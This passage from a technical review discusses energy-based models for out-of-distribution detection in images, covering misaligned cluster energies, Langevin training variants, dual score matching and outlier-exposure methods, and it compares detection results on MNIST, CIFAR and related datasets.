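E(x) = −log q₁(x) + c₁ in the first cluster, and −log q₂(x) + c₂ in the second,

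with infinite energy everywhere else. The constants c₁ and c₂ disappear from the gradient. A chain that starts in one cluster stays there and samples it correctly. If a share π of the chains start in the first cluster, all the chains together reproduce the data distribution, whatever the constants are. Zhang, Tan and Ou prove this and point out the consequence for training: the negative samples match the data, so the update is zero and nothing corrects the constants.

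A detector compares energies across clusters, so it depends on these constants. If c₁ is 100 nats too high, the detector can rank every ordinary member of the first cluster as more anomalous than an outlier near the second cluster whose energy is 50 nats above its neighbours'. Zhang, Tan and Ou call such an energy function locally meaningful but globally misaligned.

They demonstrate the problem in one dimension. Their training data are 750 points near −2 and 250 near 2, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1. The energy function is flexible, with a possible bend every 0.1 between −4 and 4, and they used persistent training with ten Langevin steps per update. The samples were good. The buffer held points in the correct 3:1 ratio, and long Langevin runs started from real data stayed close to the data. But the learned energy at −2, where three quarters of the data lie, was much higher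 than at 2, and even higher than at x = 1, where there are no data. The direction of the error varied across five further training runs.

In the true density, the energy at −2 is log 3, or 1.1 nats, lower than at 2. The point x = 1 is ten standard deviations from the nearer cluster, so its energy should be 50 nats higher than at 2. The learned energy only has to be high enough between the clusters to stop chains from crossing. After that, neither data nor negative samples reach the gap, so the energy there stops changing. The chains can presumably cross early in training, when the energy is nearly flat, which would explain how the buffer reached the right ratio.

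With this energy function, outliers at x = 1 would rank as more suspicious than the data near 2 but less suspicious than the data near −2, for an AUROC of about 0.25. Changing only the random seed could reverse the error, and the same outliers would then rank as more suspicious than all the data, for an AUROC of about 1.

An energy function can also fail in the opposite way, judging outliers well but giving poor samples. *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching* (2024), whose method needs the gradient of the log density, found that differentiating a flow's log density gave gradients too noisy to use. The paper speculates that learning the log density well and learning its gradient well are inherently in tension. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(1000x) in the log density changes its value by at most 0.01 but its gradient by up to 10. Such an error would hardly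 affect a detector, but it would disturb Langevin sampling.

### Letting the chains cross

To correct the constants, training needs negative samples that move between clusters. Zhang, Tan and Ou achieve this by adding noise. They make copies of the training images at T increasing noise levels, the last of which is almost pure Gaussian noise, and train one energy function E(x, t) on images and noise levels together:

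p(x, t) = exp(−E(x, t))/Z,

with a single Z for all levels. Sampling alternates between two moves. The first is a run of Langevin steps at the current noise level. The second keeps the image and draws a new level t with probability proportional to exp(−E(x, t)). A chain can therefore move up to a level where noise has merged the clusters, wander across, and come down in a different cluster.

The second move uses the energy values, so a wrong constant now affects the samples. Suppose the energy of one cluster is 2 nats too high at level 0, the level of clean images. For a chain in that cluster, the odds of sampling level 0 over any other level are then too low by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Clean negative samples become rarer in that cluster than clean data, so the next updates lower its energy.

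An earlier method, diffusion recovery likelihood, also uses noise levels but keeps its chains local. Gao and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to train an energy function to undo one small step of noise at a time. Given a noisy image y, the chain starts at y and looks for a cleaner image x using the energy

E(x) + ‖y − √α x‖²/(2(1 − α)),

where α is slightly below 1 when the step of noise is small. The second term holds x close to y. This makes sampling easy, but at low noise levels the chains do not travel between clusters, so their constants can still be wrong.

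Zhang, Tan and Ou first compared the methods on 50,000 points spread equally over four thin rings with radii 1 to 4. Persistent training gave stable long sampling runs, but its energy was misaligned, with higher values on the ring of radius 2 than in the empty space at radius 3.5. Its chains also rarely reached the outermost ring when started from noise. Training with noise or hybrid starts produced good samples from noise, but long runs were unstable. Recovery likelihood also produced a misaligned energy. Only the joint model had stable long runs, good new samples and correctly aligned energies.

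### Clothes against digits and letters

The comparison was repeated on small greyscale images. In the table below, the sampling results come from models trained on MNIST digits, but the AUROCs come from models trained on Fashion-MNIST, with energy or likelihood as the detection score. EMNIST here means handwritten letters. The diffusion model's likelihood is computed with the differential-equation method.

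| Method | New images from noise | Long runs from real images | MNIST | EMNIST | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid starts | good | mostly collapse to the digit 1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Persistent training | unusable | stable but badly twisted | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Recovery likelihood | twisted | stable, with stray specks | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Joint model | close to realistic | stable | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
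| Glow | not compared | not compared | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Diffusion model | not compared | not compared | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The networks in the first two rows have the same architecture and differ only in where 5% of the chains start, yet one generates good digits but detects outliers poorly, while the other detects outliers well but cannot generate digits. The energy function in the fourth row is the same size and does both, which is evidence that a model doesn't have to give up one ability for the other.

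The 5% of chains that start from noise matter so much because they force the energy function to be steep. A noise image and a picture of a shirt are roughly 35 units apart when pixels run from −1 to 1. With the step size of 0.005 used here, covering this distance in 40 steps requires a gradient of about 70,000, which lowers the energy by about 2.5 million along the way. This estimate is rough because a chain can continue over several updates, but the hybrid model's log-likelihoods do have a range of about a million. On that scale, a small relative error in the height of a cluster amounts to thousands of nats. The histogram for clothes has several separate peaks, and the outliers fall across them.

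It is less clear why persistent training detects outliers so well, given that its energies should be misaligned. The errors between clusters may be small compared with the gap between clothes and digits. If the errors have a standard deviation of s and the outliers lie 2s above the average for the data, the AUROC is still 0.98. Alternatively, the clusters in Fashion-MNIST may not be truly separate, since a continuous range of garments may connect a T-shirt to a dress. The result may also be luck, since the one-dimensional example implies that it should vary between training runs, and the table gives only one figure for each case. Repeating the training with different seeds would help to decide between these explanations.

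The joint model's advantage over persistent training is much more certain in generation than in detection, where it also depends on which images are treated as positives. With the OOD images as positives, the joint model has a higher AUPR on all three sets, for example 0.96 against 0.78 on MNIST. With the familiar images as positives, the two are almost tied on MNIST and KMNIST, and persistent training is clearly better on EMNIST, at 0.87 against 0.71.

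Zhang, Tan and Ou suggest that misalignment may explain likelihood reversal in general, but it can hardly explain the reversal in Glow, which computes its likelihood exactly and trains without Langevin chains. Misalignment is better seen as an additional fault that energy-based models can have even where an exact likelihood would detect outliers correctly.

If the joint model's energy is close to the true one, its AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST supports the view of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that ranking digits above clothes is an estimation error rather than something a perfect density would do. But Zhang, Tan and Ou don't report held-out likelihood, so we can't tell how close the model's energy is.

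They judged image quality by eye and gave no FID. Generating 100 images took about 274,000 Langevin steps for Fashion-MNIST and 724,000 for MNIST. They have not shown that the method works on colour photographs. But the joint model detects outliers quickly, scoring 10,000 test images in about two seconds, while the diffusion model needed almost two hours on the same hardware.

### How short chains distort the density

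Kim and Ye study a further problem with the common recipe. To make short chains arrive sooner, practitioners use a much larger step along the gradient than the noise calls for:

x′ = x − (α/2)∇E(x) + √β ε, with α much larger than β.

Here α is a step size, unrelated to the noise parameter above. In the correct formula, α equals β. If α is ρ times β, the step is the same as a correct Langevin step for the energy ρE. Given enough time, the chain therefore samples from a density proportional to exp(−ρE(x)), a sharpened version of the model. Training converges when this sharpened version matches the data. The model's own density is then proportional to p₀(x)^(1/ρ), which is too flat.

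Flattening harms a detector only when the clusters are also misaligned, because p₀^(1/ρ) by itself ranks all inputs exactly as p₀ does. Kim and Ye trained a network on two equal clusters at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, using ρ = 10. Under the true density, the midpoint's energy is about 49 nats higher than the clusters'. A model flattened by a factor of ten reduces this gap to about 5 nats, so a 6-nat error in the clusters' relative energy is enough to give real data a higher energy than the empty midpoint. The sampler uses 10E, so the barrier between the clusters is still as high for it as before.

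In the experiment, the short chains reproduced the data perfectly, with two narrow peaks of equal height. The model's own density had two wide peaks of very different heights, and it was higher in much of the empty region than in half of the region containing data. The peaks had the wrong sizes because each chain usually ends in the cluster it can reach by moving to lower energy from its starting point. The number of samples in a cluster therefore depends on how many starting points lead to it, and hardly at all on the probability the model assigns to it. A buffer of past samples did not help, since each chain stayed in its own cluster.

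In high dimensions, training leaves even more of the energy function unconstrained. If each of the 784 pixels of a small image starts at a random value between −1 and 1, the whole image lies at a distance of 16.2 from the origin, give or take 0.3. All chains therefore start in a thin shell. Training shapes the energy along the routes from this shell to the data, but the energy can take any value in regions that the chains never visit, and an outlier may well lie in one of those regions.

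Kim and Ye's remedy replaces the chains with a set of points spread evenly over the region where the model's density is high. An algorithm alternately moves the points towards lower energy and pushes apart any that are too close together. The average over the model is then a weighted average over these points, with weights

w_i = exp(−E(u_i)) / Σ_j exp(−E(u_j)),

where u_i is the i-th point. As in the joint model, the energy values now enter the update directly. If one cluster's energy is too low, its points get too much weight, and training raises it.

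Both methods were tested on Fashion-MNIST with a small convolutional network. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over three runs. The short chains used ρ = 200.

| OOD set | Short chains | Evenly spread points |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7 | 2.2 |
| KMNIST | 50.6 | 1.8 |
| NotMNIST | 12.3 | 7.0 |
| Constant images | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Noise | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The MNIST and KMNIST rows are the most impressive but also the least reliable, because Kim and Ye selected models by their FPR95 on validation images from those two datasets. They did not use NotMNIST or the constant images for selection. The improvement on NotMNIST is modest, and the AUPR is practically the same for both methods. The improvement on constant images is large, but the short-chain results varied widely between runs.

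The spread-out points look like real clothes, but Kim and Ye do not measure sample quality or generate new images after training. Their experiment is evidence that better negative samples improve detection, but it does not show whether generation suffers. They also say they cannot guarantee that their algorithm converges.

### Separate models for separate jobs

Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *EBM Life Cycle*, accept the division and train a different model for each purpose. They keep the maximum likelihood objective and standard architectures, and mainly change how the chains start and how long they effectively run. To synthesize images, they use runs of about 20 to 200 steps. To defend classifiers against adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that cause a wrong answer), they use runs of about 1,000 to 3,000 steps, which remove the changes but preserve the image's content.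 For density estimation, they want images to stay realistic for 50,000 steps or more.

They write that good synthesis and good density modelling "tend to be at odds with each other". In a typical energy-based model, realistic images lie in shallow valleys of fairly high energy. A short sampling chain ends in one of these valleys, but a long chain eventually leaves it for much deeper regions full of garish, oversaturated images. These regions hold most of the model's probability. This doesn't matter to a user who wants pictures, but a detector that uses the same energy would rate the garish images as more normal than photographs.

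For synthesis, Hill and colleagues train the energy function alongside a generator network, which produces starting images that the sampling chains then improve. This gives an FID of 22.1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6 for an earlier model that started its chains from noise or from a buffer of past samples.

Their density model uses two buffers. Images from a pretrained generator enter the first buffer and must undergo 50,000 to 75,000 Langevin steps before moving to the second. Only images in the second buffer serve as negative samples. The learning rate falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ during training, so the network barely changes while a chain runs and the chain's old samples remain valid for the current model. Without this reduction, long runs broke down. They also add a fixed, previously trained energy function and a Gaussian term to stabilise the longest runs.

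On CIFAR-10, the density model's images had an FID of 49.2 after 100,000 steps and 51.7 after a million. They barely deteriorated, but they were much worse than the synthesis model's images. Some of the gap is due to sample size, because the long-run figures come from 5,000 images and the synthesis model's from 50,000, and smaller samples give a higher FID. However, the density model also had an advantage, since its chains started from good images that another network had made. Hill and colleagues describe these runs as a test of whether images stay realistic.

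The paper did not test outlier detection. It calls realistic long-run samples necessary but not sufficient for a valid density, and the one-dimensional example confirms that they are not sufficient, because its long runs were stable but its energies were misaligned. The division of tasks in the paper is therefore strong evidence that existing training recipes favour one use over another, but it does not establish that the density model would detect outliers better.

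Hill and colleagues also dispute the evidence that recovery likelihood is stable over long runs. Its original test of 100,000 steps consisted of 100 steps at each of 1,000 noise levels, which they call very misleading. When they ran a version with six noise levels for 100,000 steps at the lowest level, the images became oversaturated. Images from long Langevin runs on Glow did too, even though Glow has an exact likelihood. They conclude that held-out likelihood is weak evidence of where a model puts most of its probability. Theis and colleagues made the same point with a mixture of good and bad densities. The oversaturation in Glow may partly come from the approximate Langevin steps. Decoding Gaussian noise gives exact samples from Glow, so if those look better than the long runs, the steps must have caused some of the damage.

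### Tying energies together across noise levels

Another way to align the energies is to avoid chains during training altogether. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, start from the training method of diffusion models. Take a clean image x with d pixel values and add Gaussian noise of variance s to get y. Let E(y, s) be the negative log density of images with that much noise. Its two derivatives are

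∇E(y, s) = average of (y − x)/s,

∂E/∂s = average of d/(2s) − ‖y − x‖²/(2s²),

where both averages run over the clean images x that could have produced y. An ordinary diffusion model learns only the first, which is minus the gradient of the log density. Guth and colleagues train a single energy network to match both. The training targets need only x, y and s, so this method has no negative samples.

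The energy's derivative with respect to noise level determines the constants that its derivative with respect to the image leaves unknown. In the example with clusters at −2 and 2, a point at y = 2 could only have come from the cluster at 2 if there is little noise. With more noise, it could also have come from the cluster at −2, and this is more likely if that cluster is three times as large as the other. The average of ‖y − x‖² therefore depends on the clusters' relative sizes, and so does the change in energy. At the highest noise levels, both clusters have merged into one Gaussian. Adding up the changes from there down to the clean images gives each cluster the right energy relative to the other.

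It also provides the partition function. The average energy of a Gaussian is known exactly, so subtracting one constant at the highest noise level normalises the whole model. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, a 2026 paper on a related method, lists a held-out likelihood of 3.36 bits per dimension for dual score matching on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. Guth and colleagues report that the log probabilities vary strongly with image content but do not depend on which particular images were used for training.

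If ordinary photographs differ widely in log density, the typicality test can detect only outliers with extreme energies.

Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extend the method to noise that differs between pixels or between coarse and fine detail. A missing region is then a region with very strong noise, and one trained network can fill holes or sharpen blurred images. Filling a large hole in CelebA faces gave an FID of 34.57, compared with 36.76 for the best diffusion method they tested. When they did not give the model the size of the noisy square, the size with the highest likelihood was close to the true one. A version trained on the first derivative alone failed this test. However, the test compares energies of one image under different assumptions about the noise, while a detector has to compare energies of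 different images.

Neither paper settles how well these energies detect outliers. The summary by Guth and colleagues covers generalisation, image probability and local dimension, but not outlier detection. Zilberstein and colleagues evaluate image restoration, and they use "out-of-distribution" to mean kinds of damage that were absent from training.

*Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) comes closest to a detection experiment. It uses a density model of greyscale ImageNet photographs to measure the energies of synthetic image collections. Collections resembling noise had high energies, as a detector would need. Others had energies in too narrow a band, or had a wide range of energies that was still shifted from that of real photographs. These comparisons are between whole collections, and separating individual images is harder.

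Correct alignment would not remove the preference for simple images either. In Zilberstein and colleagues' face restorations, smoother faces generally had higher probability than detailed ones, the same tendency that makes flows accept blurred pictures. In the stochastic-interpolants paper, however, the model gave sharper images higher likelihood than blurry ones. The paper also reports a better held-out likelihood than dual score matching on the same ImageNet benchmark. If both observations hold up on the same images, one well-fitted energy model would flag a blurred photograph as suspicious and another would not.

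## Training an energy function to detect outliers

A network can also learn directly to tell outliers from familiar inputs, using examples of both. On the standard pairs of image datasets, this usually works much better than using likelihood. Whether the resulting energy function still describes the density of the data depends on where the training outliers come from.

### What a discriminator learns

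Take a network with output E(x), and let D(x) = 1/(1 + exp(E(x))) be its estimate of the probability that x is in-distribution, so that low energy again means familiar. As before, p₀ is the density of the training data and p₁ the density of the outliers that the detector will meet. The training outliers may be different, so call their density p_out. With equal numbers of familiar inputs and outliers, a point x contributes

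−p₀(x) log D(x) − p_out(x) log(1 − D(x))

to the standard classification loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives D = p₀/(p₀ + p_out). Since exp(−E) = D/(1 − D), the best energy function is

E(x) = log p_out(x) − log p₀(x).

Unequal numbers only add a constant. If p_out equals p₁, this is the Neyman–Pearson ratio, and no detector can do better.

When the outliers are uniform noise, E is the negative log density of the data, so the discriminator ranks inputs exactly as likelihood does. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) see no reason why learning to tell photographs from uniform noise should help a discriminator detect photographs of subjects outside the training data.

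When the outliers are not uniformly distributed, exp(−E) is proportional to p₀/p_out, the ratio of the data density to the outlier density, and samples drawn from the model follow that ratio instead of p₀. For example, if a garden camera takes four kinds of picture and the outliers come from cameras elsewhere, the samples will under-represent the kinds that are also common on the other cameras.

| Picture | Share of data | Share of outliers | exp(−E) | Share of samples from exp(−E) |
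|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lawn | 60% | 30% | 2 | 11% |
| Cat | 30% | 5% | 6 | 33% |
| Hedgehog | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 55% |
| Parked car | 5% | 64.5% | 0.08 | 0.4% |

Hedgehogs make up 5% of the data but 55% of the samples drawn from this energy, because they are ten times rarer among the outliers. The energy still detects these outliers better than the exact density p₀, which does not distinguish hedgehogs from parked cars. Its AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.75 for p₀.

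Multiplying exp(−E) by p_out would recover p₀. That is possible when the outliers come from a distribution with a known formula, such as Gaussian noise, but nobody knows the density of a collection of web photographs. One could still sample pictures from the collection with weights exp(−E). This would reproduce the right proportions, but only among pictures already in the collection.

In practice, training against uniform noise gives neither good outlier detection nor a good generative fit, although it seems as if it should give both. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. It recognised noise perfectly, but its mean AUROC on seven other image sets was 0.459, compared with 0.571 for the likelihood of a PixelCNN++. The ideal solutions for the two models rank all inputs identically, but the trained models gave very different results. On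 SVHN, the discriminator scored 0.712 and PixelCNN++ scored 0.071. On photographs of classrooms, they scored 0.347 and 0.890 respectively.

The discriminator's loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs, too soon for E to have reached the negative log density. To match it, −E would have to average roughly 14,000 bits, or 9,700 nats, on CIFAR-10 images, which is the difference between the code lengths of uniform noise and of CIFAR-10 under the small Glow. But at −E = 20 the loss on an image is already 2 × 10⁻⁹, so training has almost no error left to reduce. Langevin training avoids this problem because its negative samples become harder to reject as the model improves.

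### Two hinges and the gap between them

Liu and colleagues start with a trained classifier, read an energy from its outputs, and fine-tune the network on CIFAR-10 together with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. They first remove every outlier that also appears in the CIFAR sets. To the usual classification loss they add, with a weight of 0.1, the average of

max(0, E(x) − m_in)²

over familiar images and the average of

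max(0, m_out − E(x))²

over outliers. Each term is a squared hinge, a cost that is zero on one side of a margin. For CIFAR-10 the margins are m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. A familiar image with energy −20 costs 3² = 9, while one at −24 or −40 costs nothing. An outlier at −10 costs 25, and one above −5 costs nothing. Liu and colleagues also tried a single hinge on the difference between the two energies. The difference settled down but the energies themselves did not, so they kept two separate margins.

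Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one GPU. The mean FPR95 over six outlier sets fell from 33.0% to 3.3%, and the mean AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.989. The classification error fell slightly, from 5.16% to 4.87%. The improvement was smaller with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. FPR95 fell from 73.6% to 47.6%, and the classification error rose from 24.0% to 24.6%. These results come from a single fine-tuning run for each data set.

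This loss does not require a calibrated density. It does not include the partition function, and it is the same for energies of −24 and −40, even though the corresponding densities differ by a factor of about nine million.

Bitterwolf and colleagues work out the ideal energy for an input that could have come from either source. If q is the probability that it is in-distribution, its expected cost between the margins is q(E − m_in)² + (1 − q)(m_out − E)², which is smallest at

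E = q·m_in + (1 − q)·m_out.

The energy falls steadily as q rises, so it ranks images in the same order as a discriminator between the data and the training outliers. Its scale is very different, though. It stays between −23 and −5, so the density exp(−E) can be at most e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times higher on a CIFAR-10 image than on an outlier.

That energy gap is large enough for a detector but far too small for sampling. By the small Glow's figures, about 2¹⁰⁶⁰⁰ of the 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible images are typical CIFAR-10 images. If all the others had an energy of −5, the probability that a sample from exp(−E) would look like CIFAR-10 would be roughly 10⁻⁴²⁰⁰.

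### Other losses, much the same ranking

Several other methods train on outliers and differ mainly in the loss. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) fine-tunes a classifier to spread its prediction evenly over all classes on outliers, and treats low confidence as a sign of an outlier. Another method adds a background class for outliers to the classifier.

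Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the output for the background class ranks inputs by p₀/p_out, just as the tuned energy does. Outlier exposure in a classifier adds something else. With K classes, the ideal prediction for class y is

q·p(y|x) + (1 − q)/K,

where p(y|x) is the probability of the class for a familiar input. The classifier's confidence thus depends both on q and on how clearly the image belongs to one class. This can do harm. Suppose a classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, and the training outliers are poker chips. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the ideal classifier predicts all countries equally for it, exactly as it does for a poker chip. A discriminator would have no trouble telling them apart.

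Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same architecture for all these methods, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and about nine million web photographs from OpenImages as the outliers. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, and the mean is over seven test sets not used in training.

| Method | Mean | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.6 | 10.4 | 65.6 |
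| Outlier exposure | 15.2 | 9.6 | 54.1 |
| Background class | 18.8 | 2.4 | 72.0 |
| Discriminator trained separately | 23.5 | 6.2 | 83.8 |
| Discriminator sharing layers with a classifier | 19.6 | 4.7 | 77.5 |
| The same discriminator, multiplied by class confidence | 16.0 | 8.6 | 58.8 |

A simple discriminator achieves most of the benefit of energy fine-tuning, and more of it when it shares layers with a classifier. The methods are equivalent only in their ideal solutions, so their results can still differ on particular test sets, as those of energy fine-tuning and the discriminator do on SVHN. But their average results are close enough to suggest that energy fine-tuning works more because it trains on outliers than because it uses an energy function.

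### Outlier exposure for a density model

Hendrycks and colleagues also applied outlier exposure to PixelCNN++. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for two epochs with the loss

max(0, n + bits(x_in) − bits(x_out)),

where n is the number of pixels and bits(x) is the negative log-likelihood. The loss is zero once an outlier takes at least one more bit per pixel than a familiar image. The outliers again came from 80 Million Tiny Images. The table gives the AUROC before and after.

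| OOD set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Places365 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Random extreme pixel values | 0.442 | 0.565 |
| Mean of eight sets | 0.658 | 0.837 |

The reversal on SVHN disappears, but the detector is still weak on that dataset. At the threshold where it catches 95% of SVHN images, it also wrongly flags 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

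Hendrycks and colleagues use bits per pixel as their detection score, but they do not report how the average for CIFAR-10 changed during fine-tuning. The margin loss would not prevent that average from rising. If familiar images went from 10,000 to 12,000 bits and outliers from 9,000 to 14,000, the loss would fall to zero while the model's fit worsened by 2,000 bits per image. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022), which concerns mobile robots, guards against this by training a RealNVP flow on a similar margin term plus the ordinary likelihood loss, which penalizes every extra bit needed to encode a normal image.

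The penalty experiment by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath indicated that a model like PixelCNN++ can fit its data well and also assign low likelihood to known outliers. The density always integrates to one, so any probability that training removes from outliers can go to images like the training data. The two aims conflict only where outliers and data overlap, or where the network cannot change the likelihood of one without changing that of the other.

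### Outliers that nobody foresaw

An obvious objection to all these methods is that the outliers an engineer chooses for training may differ from those that appear in use. In the garden example, suppose the new outliers come from a hedgehog shelter. The trained energy ranks a hedgehog as the most normal picture, so its AUROC is only 0.025. The plain density p₀ would reach 0.95, because hedgehogs are rare in the garden.

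Experimental results are somewhat better than this example suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers, and its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis rose from 0.964 to 0.998, although the training outliers included nothing similar. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier's mean AUPR was 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and 85.1% with 30, and adding more classes hardly helped. Training with about 50,000 images from the large web collection worked nearly as well as using all of it.

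Training on a narrow set of outliers is much less effective. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their discriminator with SVHN as the only outliers, it detected SVHN perfectly, but on seven other sets it accepted an average of 73% of the outliers, against about 66% for an ordinary classifier. It also accepted all the uniform noise. A network may even learn a difference unrelated to image content. When the familiar images and the outliers had been shrunk with different resizing methods, the discriminator used that difference to separate its training images perfectly and failed to generalise.

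Outliers that closely resemble the data are the hardest to detect. The discriminator that shared layers with a classifier had an AUROC of only 0.683 for detecting CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.896 for an ordinary classifier with no outlier training. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar limit with a scene classifier, where outlier exposure raised the AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of scene only from 0.615 to 0.631.

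Replacing OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images reduced the discriminator's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 77.5% to 24.7%. However, both CIFAR sets were selected from 80 Million Tiny Images. Removing the CIFAR images leaves many others from the same source, so CIFAR-100 is hardly an unforeseen outlier for such a detector. The same reservation applies to the CIFAR-100 results of Hendrycks and colleagues. The collection's creators have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.

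### Outliers made from the training images

In *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) make outliers by transforming the training images instead of using a second dataset. They cut out patches, shuffle pieces, rotate, blur, add noise, or keep only the edges. They then fine-tune a trained classifier for ten epochs to give the altered images higher energy.

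Wu and colleagues derive a condition under which such outliers cover unforeseen ones. Suppose the energy changes by at most B per unit of distance between the network's representations of two images. If an unforeseen outlier lies at distance d from some altered image, its energy is at most Bd lower than that image's. So if the altered image's energy is more than Bd + γ above that of a familiar image, the outlier's energy is more than γ above it too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a trained classifier need not meet this condition. The theorem mostly restates the coverage problem, because nobody can measure d for outliers that have not yet been seen.

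They also object to the two hinges. The partition function Z changes during fine-tuning, so lowering the energy of familiar images need not raise their density. Their replacement depends only on the difference between two energies, in which log Z cancels. For a familiar image x and an altered version x′ of another image, it rewards a high value of

log σ((E(x′) − E(x))/β),

where σ is the logistic function and β sets the scale.

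Cancelling Z does not turn this into maximum likelihood for the data. Given one familiar and one altered image in unknown order, the odds that the first is the familiar one are the ratio p₀/p_out at the first image divided by the same ratio at the second. The loss is smallest when the energies reproduce these odds, which means

E(x) = β[log p_out(x) − log p₀(x)] + a constant.

This is the same solution as the discriminator's, with altered training images as the outliers. The table compares the AUROC of the classifier's energy before tuning with the results for both losses.

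| Familiar data | OOD set | Before tuning | Two hinges | Energy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.918 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean of six sets | 0.900 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.774 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean of six sets | 0.802 | 0.833 | 0.880 |

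On CIFAR-10 the two losses perform almost equally well, so the changing Z did little harm there. On CIFAR-100 the new loss is clearly better on average but makes the closest outliers harder to detect.

Simple alterations had failed for other researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a classifier trained against noisy copies of its images soon memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator without labels against CIFAR-10 images in which 10% of the pixels had random values, and its AUROC on SVHN was 0.551. Wu and colleagues probably benefited from using a classifier already trained on the ten classes, and from using six kinds of alteration instead of one.

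### Perturbing an image along the data

Every method described so far takes its outliers from a fixed distribution, so what the energy function learns depends on that distribution. Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, avoid this by drawing negative samples from the model while controlling where the sampling happens. Their method, Manifold Projection-Diffusion Recovery, builds on recovery likelihood, which trains an energy function to undo Gaussian noise.

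They argue that Gaussian noise is a poor choice for detection because the negative samples stay close to the training images and cover little of the input space. CIFAR-10 images appear to vary in very few independent directions, so almost all of the added noise looks like grain. The energy function learns to reject grainy copies of its training images, but it is rarely trained on clean images with the wrong shape or colour.

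The method first trains an autoencoder, which compresses an image x to a short code and reconstructs it, and then leaves the autoencoder fixed. Each training update of the energy function has five steps:

1. Encode a training image x as a code z.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the code to get z̃.
3. Decode z̃. The result looks like a plausible image with a different shape or colour.
4. Run a short Langevin chain on the code, starting from z̃, and decode its end point. Then run a second short chain on the pixels from there. The end of the second chain is the negative sample.
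5. Lower the energy of x and raise that of the negative sample.

Both chains use the energy

E(x) + ‖z̃ − f(x)‖²/(2σ²),

where f is the encoder and σ the size of the noise. The second term keeps the chain near images whose codes resemble z̃. Starting with the code lets the chain change a whole shape in a few steps, which would take many small steps in pixels.

Yoon and colleagues prove that this gives a consistent estimate of the data's density. The training objective is to maximise the probability of recovering x from z̃, and its optimum is a model whose recovery probabilities match those of the data. By Bayes' rule, this means

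p₀(x)·p(z̃|x)/p₀(z̃) = p(x)·p(z̃|x)/p(z̃),

where p is the model. The factor p(z̃|x) depends only on the fixed encoder and the noise, so it cancels, leaving p₀(x)/p(x) = p₀(z̃)/p(z̃). The left side depends only on x and the right side only on z̃, so both are constant. Because both densities integrate to one, the constant is 1 and p equals p₀.

This result is evidence against a conflict in principle between outlier detection and generative fit. Training a discriminator on different outliers changes its optimum, but using a different autoencoder here changes how training proceeds while the optimum remains the density of the data. In theory, an engineer can therefore choose the perturbation to suit detection without giving up generative fit.

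The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent the true density, a noise distribution that can produce any code from any image, and exact negative samples. The actual training runs use short chains, penalise large energies, and divide the second term of the energy by 10,000 to balance the two terms. Yoon and colleagues report no held-out likelihood on images, so we don't know how close the trained energy comes to the true density.

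### How well it detects, and whether it can generate

On MNIST, Yoon and colleagues removed one digit from the training set and treated it as the outlier. This is much harder than detecting another data set, because the unfamiliar digit shares its strokes and background with the familiar ones. They tried two kinds of energy function. One is an ordinary network with a single output, and the other is the reconstruction error of a second autoencoder:

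E(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The table gives the AUPR for the five hardest digits.

| Missing digit | Plain autoencoder | Normalized autoencoder | New method, single output | New method, reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.802 | 0.764 | 0.844 |
| 4 | 0.204 | 0.648 | 0.823 | 0.711 |
| 5 | 0.259 | 0.716 | 0.741 | 0.757 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.789 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
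| 9 | 0.113 | 0.441 | 0.478 | 0.569 |

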